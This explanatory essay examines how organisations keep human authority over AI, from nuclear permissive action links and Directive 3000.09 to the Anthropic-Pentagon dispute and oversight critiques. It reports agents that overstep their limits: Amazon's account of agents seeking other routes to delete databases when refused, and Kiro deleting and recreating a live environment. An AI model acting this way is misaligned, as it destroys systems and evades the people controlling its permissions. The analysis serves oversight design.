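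Both studies examined ordinary software. The oversight version has no measured results of its own, and its countermeasures come from general cybersecurity practice. The researchers call their list a minimal starting point, to which each organisation must add the weaknesses of its own hardware and software. They also recommend estimating how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do, because STRIDE alone doesn't establish which threats to address first. Even so, the framework improves on an analysis that leaves people out, because it covers bribery, forged instructions and understaffing alongside software flaws.

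Overseers who are protected from attack can still judge badly. Our clerk could have a secure phone, an encrypted connection and complete independence, and still approve a forged invoice after a long day of checking genuine ones.

Security and judgment also overlap, because an attacker can exploit poor judgment. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* points out that a plausible but misleading output may do more harm than an obvious error, since the operator is less likely to catch it. How well human review works therefore depends partly on whether reviewers have independent evidence, how much work and time pressure they face, and whether they can challenge the AI. A red-team exercise could vary these conditions. Testers could send our clerk a false invoice on a quiet morning, then another at the end of the quarter with an urgent message seemingly from the owner. If the clerk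 caught only the first, the company would know it had to address pressure as well as forged documents.

Some failures will get through even then, so the approver should not be the only defence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* announces advice from agencies in at least seven countries on AI in operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the advice combines human-in-the-loop decisions with failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. For our company, a failsafe could be a daily transfer limit at the bank that the clerk cannot raise, which would cap the loss whether the clerk was deceived, threatened, bribed or tired.

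## What secures human authority over the use of force?

Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong target, whereas our company can cap its loss on a bad payment and may even get the money back. Armed forces were therefore looking for ways to keep decisions about the use of force with people long before AI. The United States has tried at least four methods. A directive sets out what the military's own staff must do. A contract limits what the military may do with a supplier's product. Deployment design determines where an AI model runs and who operates the filters around it. A physical lock keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

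### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is a policy requirement, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase also appeared in the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described it as a centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

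The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The phrase therefore does not require a person to approve each attack. For an autonomous weapon, human judgment may consist of deciding where and when to switch it on, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Arms Control Association criticised the 2023 revision for again leaving "appropriate levels" unexplained. A single definition would be hard to write because a person may have only a few seconds to decide when a gun is defending a ship against missiles, but hours when a strike is planned.

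Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its interface must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to deactivate it. The services must test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and retest them after changes.

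Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The review covers the weapon system rather than each use of it, much like a company's decision to let an agent make payments without approving each one.

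The directive also has gaps in coverage. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

A deputy secretary of defense approved the directive, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for an update. The department may soon have more autonomous weapons to review. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous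 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on preparations for a new command that Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### A code inside the weapon

Control of nuclear weapons once depended on orders in much the same way. In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. Americans had to keep custody of them, but in 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew, touring the bases with members of Congress, saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single soldier with a rifle. A pilot who overpowered or ignored that soldier could have taken off with a working weapon.

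In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. A permissive action link is a coded switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming process. If a president orders an attack, the military sends the crew the unlock code along with the order. The crew enters the code, which closes the switch and allows arming and firing to continue. Later versions use longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Their designers also buried the switch among the weapon's components, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to get around it.

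Before the lock, a crew could use the bomb without the president's permission, though not lawfully. The lock made the bomb unusable without a code, which would normally arrive only with the president's order. It does well on the three tests for a reference monitor: arming the weapon requires going through the switch, tampering is difficult, and the code check is simple enough for experts to examine completely.

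The two-person rule guards against misuse by insiders. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. It is mostly a staffing rule, but hardware can enforce it. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another centre must normally take part before missiles launch. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches relies on the same idea, but its purpose is to protect people from wrongful identification.

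### What the lock leaves to people

A permissive action link unlocks a nuclear weapon for anyone who enters the right code, so it secures presidential authority only while the code stays with people who will release it on a president's order. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach the president. If a president also gives such commanders the codes, they can unlock the weapons without a president's order.

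Carelessness could also defeat a code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock code for those missiles at eight zeros until 1977, because commanders worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros. Presidents carry a card with codes that identify them to the officers who send a launch order. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2001, wrote in a memoir that the Clinton White House had once lost the card for months.

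The lock also does not ensure that the decision is sound. The two-person rule binds the crews but not the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch missiles, after he asked in 1973 how a crew could know that an order came from a sane president. No change to the lock could have given crews a way to know this.

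Locks can also prevent a use that the president wants. Until the 1990s, American missile submarines operated without an unlock code from outside, partly because an attack might have cut off communications before a code could reach them. They relied instead on procedures that involved several officers.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense tested limits written in a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the department used a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance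 of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The department formally did so on 3 March.

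The department objected to giving a company a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had stated at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would have been an approval gate controlled by a company executive. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic maintained that military decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, reads the exceptions differently. In an institute statement, its fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says it may not embed itself in military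 systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic had few ways to exercise such a veto. The district court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the department's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

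Anthropic would therefore have learned of a breach through a news report, a leak or a conversation. In one possible example from the record, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the department counted the question as a reason for distrust. A supplier that can check compliance only by asking is in a weak position if the customer holds its questions against it.

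### Two courts, two laws

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute. That statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin interpreted this to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

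On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as stating that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

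Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law applied only to deceptive or subversive acts, not to a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.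 Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by that month.

The contract thus gave Anthropic grounds to refuse, and it did. But the department could respond by replacing Anthropic, so the two limits now constrain very little of the department's use of AI.

### OpenAI's cloud deployment

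OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement permits all lawful purposes but respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. In early March, after public criticism, the company said the parties had added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

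OpenAI argued that this arrangement was safer than a usage policy alone because it also included technical safeguards. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI would keep control of its "safety stack", including classifiers that check how people use the models, and staff with security clearances would stay involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral critic, since he led a rival that had just lost the business, and he later apologised for the memo.

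The clause on weapons is narrower than the general promise. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not require a person to select each target. OpenAI said that the contract fixes these standards as they stood at signing, so a weaker directive later would not loosen the contract's limits, but this does not make the 2023 directive stricter.

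Outsiders can check little of this. *The Intercept* had to sue for the records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which covers the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### Are technical limits firmer than contract terms?

The table compares the four means as the United States has used them.

| Means | What it prevents | Who can change it | How a breach would come to light |
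|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Use of unreviewed or poorly tested autonomous weapons, if staff comply | The department's leaders, who can also waive the review | Internal tests and legal reviews, or reports to Congress |
| Anthropic's contract | Nothing directly, but the company can object or withdraw | Both parties, though the department can choose another supplier | A leak, a news report or a contractor's remark |
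| OpenAI's deployment design | Running the model on a weapon, and requests that the filters recognise and block | OpenAI for its filters, both parties for the place where the model runs | Filters and logs, if the request itself reveals the purpose |
| Permissive action link and two-person rule | Arming a weapon without the code, or one person acting alone | The president, who decides who may hold the codes | A disabled weapon, missing code material or a report by the second person |

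One advantage of a filter over a contract term is that it can refuse a request at once, without anyone having to discover a breach. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although the agency's work was legitimate and nobody had broken a contract. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow that use, which shows that a supplier can loosen a technical limit as well as impose one.

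How reliably a filter limits use depends on who runs it. If the department hosts the model on its own servers, its engineers may be able to change or remove the filter, so the limit again depends on their willingness to comply. If the supplier runs the filter, the limit depends on the supplier's willingness to keep it in place. Hegseth had warned Anthropic that the department might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without restrictions.

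A supplier also sees the requests sent to its model but not how the answers are used. An analyst might ask a cloud model to pick out the military vehicles in an aerial photograph. The request looks the same whether the answer goes into a weekly report or to a weapon that will attack those vehicles without further review. Keeping the model off drones doesn't prevent someone from sending its answers to one. Surveillance may be easier to detect, because thousands of similar requests about private individuals form a pattern, but the supplier would need to see all of them and know whom they concerned.

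Supplier control also creates a legal difficulty, because the more effectively a supplier can enforce its limits, the stronger the government's argument for excluding it. The appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to change new versions of Claude as a risk, even though the company had no access to models already in use. On that reasoning, a filter that a company can update during a military operation would seem even riskier, unless the department has agreed to it.

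Permissive action links avoided this conflict because the government held the codes to its own weapons. The government could put a similar lock on an autonomous weapon that let it fire only after two officers approved the target. Under the directive's definitions, a weapon that always worked this way would be semi-autonomous. It would also need a working communications link to those officers, but militaries want autonomous weapons partly for places where an enemy is jamming communications.

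## What can technical controls not settle?

If a weapon could fire only after two officers approved the target, the armed forces would still have to choose the officers, set a time limit for their decision and decide what happens to an officer who refuses. Our company's payment gate leaves similar decisions to the owner.

### What a gate takes as given

Somebody has to decide which actions need human oversight. In an article for the IAPP, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan suggest looking for the points where AI makes decisions with financial, legal or health consequences. A customer service chatbot that tells people where to find a form may need only occasional oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person in the loop. They think constant human intervention would probably add errors in some tasks, such as adjusting the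 colours of photographs by fixed criteria.

The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts its AI projects with a classification tree, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. The tree covers a project's use of personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether it needs human involvement. The answers determine how risky the bank considers the project and which controls apply. Software could apply the tree, but the bank itself has to decide whether a project needs human involvement.

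Who should oversee an AI system depends on what the oversight is for. Dinstein and Kim would pick someone who knows the subject if the aim is accuracy, and someone who knows the relevant law if the aim is compliance. If the aim is fairness, the organisation first has to define fairness and decide how to measure it. A bank can check that a signature came from the enrolled phone, but not that the phone's owner knows the company's suppliers.

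The approver also needs time and information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the overseer has the information, notices it and interprets it correctly. A gate with a trusted display can show the payee and the amount and hold the payment for two days, but it can't free up an hour for the owner to review it.

Refusing also puts a burden on the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues list effort, delay, money and reputation among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. A clerk who refuses an invoice may have to phone the supplier, explain the late payment to a manager and miss a target, while approving it takes one tap. In the formal models of approval, approving and refusing are equally burdensome.

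Someone must also be accountable for the result. SiliconANGLE discusses an agent that leaked sensitive data by using its legitimate access to a company's customer data and its permission to send email. A security platform can validate the agent's identity, access and action, but the company still has to decide whether the outcome was acceptable.

### When the AI gives advice

Gates suit payments because a payment happens at a definite moment, and the bank can refuse to let it happen. An AI's recommendation about a loan or a welfare benefit has no such moment. It takes effect through the official who reads it, and that official normally signs the decision anyway. A cryptographic signature would prove that the official signed, which nobody disputes, but it would leave open how far the official relied on the AI, as in the SCHUFA case.

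A 2016 Wisconsin case illustrates the difficulty. It concerned COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the program. It upheld the defendant Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

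In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that this reasoning is circular. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may only accompany a sentence that the judge would have imposed anyway.

Judges may also be unable to tell whether a score influenced them. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, and argues that people don't notice this.

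Software can help a little by withholding the score until the official has entered a preliminary decision. Green cites evidence that this improves how people use algorithms, but an official in a hurry could type anything to unlock the score.

### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

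Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping, as European regulators have recognised. A right to human review after the decision helps only people who know they have it and can exercise it, and the harm may have happened by then.

People with discretion over a system's output can trust it too much or override it too often. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

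Green found no policy that defined "meaningful" oversight. Its usual components are the power to override the algorithm, an explanation of the output, and an instruction to consider all the evidence. Green finds little evidence that the first two improve decisions, and thinks the third is very hard to carry out. Part of the problem is that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

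Green's second criticism, which would apply even if reviewers were excellent, is that oversight policies make a questionable system easier to defend. An agency can praise the algorithm for outperforming people and also reassure critics that people check it. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when criticized. Better reviewers might catch more false matches by a police facial recognition system, but that would not address objections to the surveillance itself.

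Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", which starts with an agency justifying a system in writing before adopting it. The agency must assess whether the use is one that governments should never allow, how much individual discretion the decision requires, and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes.

If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decision. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. Green suggests running these experiments with laypeople first and then practitioners, and monitoring the results after launch.

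The public or an elected body must then approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a comparable process for surveillance technology. Since 2018, its departments have had to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using it.

The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Green cites one evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green also uses "human oversight" to mean only judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, so the argument does not count against other kinds of oversight, such as reviewing a year of outcomes.

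It also doesn't transfer directly to our payment. An owner who checks whether the company ordered the goods has information the agent may lack, so the owner isn't trying to out-predict a machine. But Green's burden of proof is worth adopting. The company can test whether the owner catches false invoices before it relies on the owner's approval.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Oversight can also determine who is blamed when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame an accident on a human who had limited control over an automated system. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

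One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps.

Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. It later emerged that managers had chosen to keep the reactor running rather than shut it down to deal with a recurring blockage, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

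Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

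A well-built approval gate could make this problem worse. The clerk's signature is excellent evidence that a person approved the 5,000-dollar payment, but it does not record that the owner demanded forty approvals by five o'clock. If the company stored the queue length and the deadline with each signature, investigators would also have evidence about the people who set those conditions.

### Oversight in layers

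Gaube and colleagues share many of these concerns, citing Green on the illusion of control and Elish on scapegoats, but they don't conclude that oversight is a mistake. Their framework places oversight within a larger system of risk management that runs from staff through managers and organisations to regulators and government.

One proposal is to have at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs. Systemic oversight involves looking for problems across many cases, and can include retraining the AI or redesigning the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

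In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a wrong finding in one patient's scan. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients, and a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups. For our company's hiring tool, the layers could be the recruiter who reads each application, an analyst who compares a year of rejections, and a compliance officer with the authority to suspend the tool.

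This answers the first of Green's criticisms well, because the analyst can have a biased tool changed. It also makes it harder to blame everything on the recruiter. It answers the second less well, because it mostly concerns how to oversee a system an organisation has decided to use, while Green wants the organisation to justify using it at all.

The framework also lacks evidence that it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. Finding such a flaw in a plan before launch is useful, but the exercise did not measure how many bad decisions the layers would stop. The framework also allows one person to fill every layer, as might happen in a company of three, but this removes much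 of the independence that makes a second layer useful.

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many AI agents interact. Such systems might need guardrails that people set before deployment.

### Can people exercise authority in advance?

It is debatable whether people are still in charge when they set limits beforehand and an automated check applies them. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that approving each step isn't necessarily the "gold standard". In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but soon do the job poorly. The article compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. Anthropic's trial with professional testers supports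 the general point.

Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the logs attribute an action to an agent working on Eric's behalf rather than to Eric. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. Permissions come in layers: fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower policies that software generates for each task based on what the user wants.

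Others in the security business give similar advice. *The Authority Gap*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recommends that people audit an agent's guardrails instead of its individual transactions. It argues that a strategy has already failed if it relies on someone spotting a deviation of 0.05 millimetres in a 10,000-line log. A report by Amazon's AWS, which Markovic summarises, advises companies to start with human approval and widen an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire". It also advises them to set the limits outside the agent and keep the option of narrowing them.

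Setting a rule in advance is a sound way to exercise authority. An owner who forbids payments to new accounts has decided the question once, with time to think. People already accept this kind of authority in other settings. For example, a board that caps a manager's spending still controls the budget even if it never sees the receipts.

Nobody can write a limit for a case they haven't imagined. Green describes this as a familiar dilemma in public services, where rules make decisions consistent and discretion lets officials respond to circumstances that the rule-makers did not foresee. Suppose our company's limits let the agent pay a deposit to a regular supplier, and the supplier goes bankrupt that morning. The owner would have refused to pay, but no limit mentioned bankruptcy. A rule to "ask about anything unusual" would still require translating the owner's wishes into something software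 can check. A company can absorb an occasional lost deposit, but someone wrongly denied a benefit by a rule has a stronger claim to human review.

The law also limits how much of their oversight people can do in advance. Article 14 requires oversight during use, so setting limits beforehand would not be enough for the hiring tool, although limits combined with monitoring and a working stop button might comply. The UK's data protection test is harder to meet because it depends on whether a person was involved in taking the decision itself, and a manager who set a cut-off score months earlier arguably played no part in rejecting a particular applicant.

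The automated check also needs oversight, partly because software may misread what a user wants when it generates a policy. Brandwine also describes agents that fixate on a destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another way to do it when they lack permission. Explaining the reason for a refusal gave Amazon much better results, but an explanation is only an instruction to the model. The Next Web concludes that none of Amazon's layers is foolproof.

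Somebody therefore has to examine what the check lets through. People can realistically review a sample of 20 actions out of 1,000, but not approve all 1,000. A sample reveals mistakes only after the fact, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand. *Governing AI Agents*, from the Wharton business school's AI lab, recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. Such review can work alongside limits set in advance if these changes are few enough for the reviewers to study.

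Brandwine's rule about responsibility could also create a new moral crumple zone. An employee may deploy an agent with permissions that another team designed, because management wants more automation. If the agent deletes a database, the employee answers for a system they barely controlled. IBM has warned that relying on humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", and holding a deployer responsible when they had little choice could have the same effect. End-to-end accountability would also include whoever set the permissions and whoever demanded the automation.

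When people set limits in advance, they keep authority over the general policy but give up the individual decision. This seems well suited to frequent actions that the company can undo, but poorly suited to decisions in which the person affected is owed individual consideration.

### What rules fail to achieve without machinery

A December 2025 outage at Amazon shows the opposite weakness. It hit a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* had cited employees who said the outage lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

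Gizmodo reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but in this case the agent was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. The accounts disagree about how much the AI was to blame, but both involve access that was too broad. If the report about approvals is right, Amazon had a two-person rule, but its permissions let the work bypass it.

Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, accused Amazon of defending its AI's reputation more energetically than its engineers', which fits Elish's pattern. Amazon also added a mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is slightly at odds with Brandwine's scepticism about human approval, although people presumably grant access far less often than an agent takes a step. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the review covers access for agents.

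People follow rules partly because breaking them has consequences. Brandwine notes that agents, unlike people, do not fear losing their jobs or going to jail. A policy requirement can therefore influence an agent only through the people who run it, and they may discover a violation after the money or data is gone.

People are also more likely to bypass rules when following them is slow. The AWS report, which draws on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, found that some organisations still apply reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the policy ends up "pushing it underground". Boston University's chief information officer estimates that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, some of it "going rogue". The interviews can't show how common this is,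 and AWS sells the kind of infrastructure that the report recommends. But people have an incentive to ignore an unenforced rule if obeying it would delay their work. Green's public reviews would need to be quick enough that people don't bypass them too.

A technical control can also protect the person who has to refuse a request. If the bank won't release a payment without the owner's signature, a clerk at our company can truthfully tell an angry supplier that they have no power to release it. If the company had only a staff rule, the clerk would have to refuse personally.

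The table compares the two approaches as a company would meet them.

| | Technical control | Policy requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Actions that pass through the mechanism and that software can recognise, such as a transfer above a set sum | Anything people can put into words, including how they use advice, but it binds only people |
| Evidence | Signatures, logs and tests of the mechanism, which can establish that a person approved an exact action | Training records, interviews, audits and results on planted errors, which give indirect evidence of judgment |
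| Typical failure | A valid approval of a bad action, a route around the gate, or permissions that are too broad | Staff skip the rule under pressure, or follow it only on paper |
| Cost | Engineering and maintenance, plus a delay for each action it holds | Little to write, but much more to train, staff and audit, and slow reviews drive work out of sight |
| Who can override | Whoever controls the permissions, the rule's settings or the enrolment of devices | Management officially, and in practice anyone willing to ignore it |
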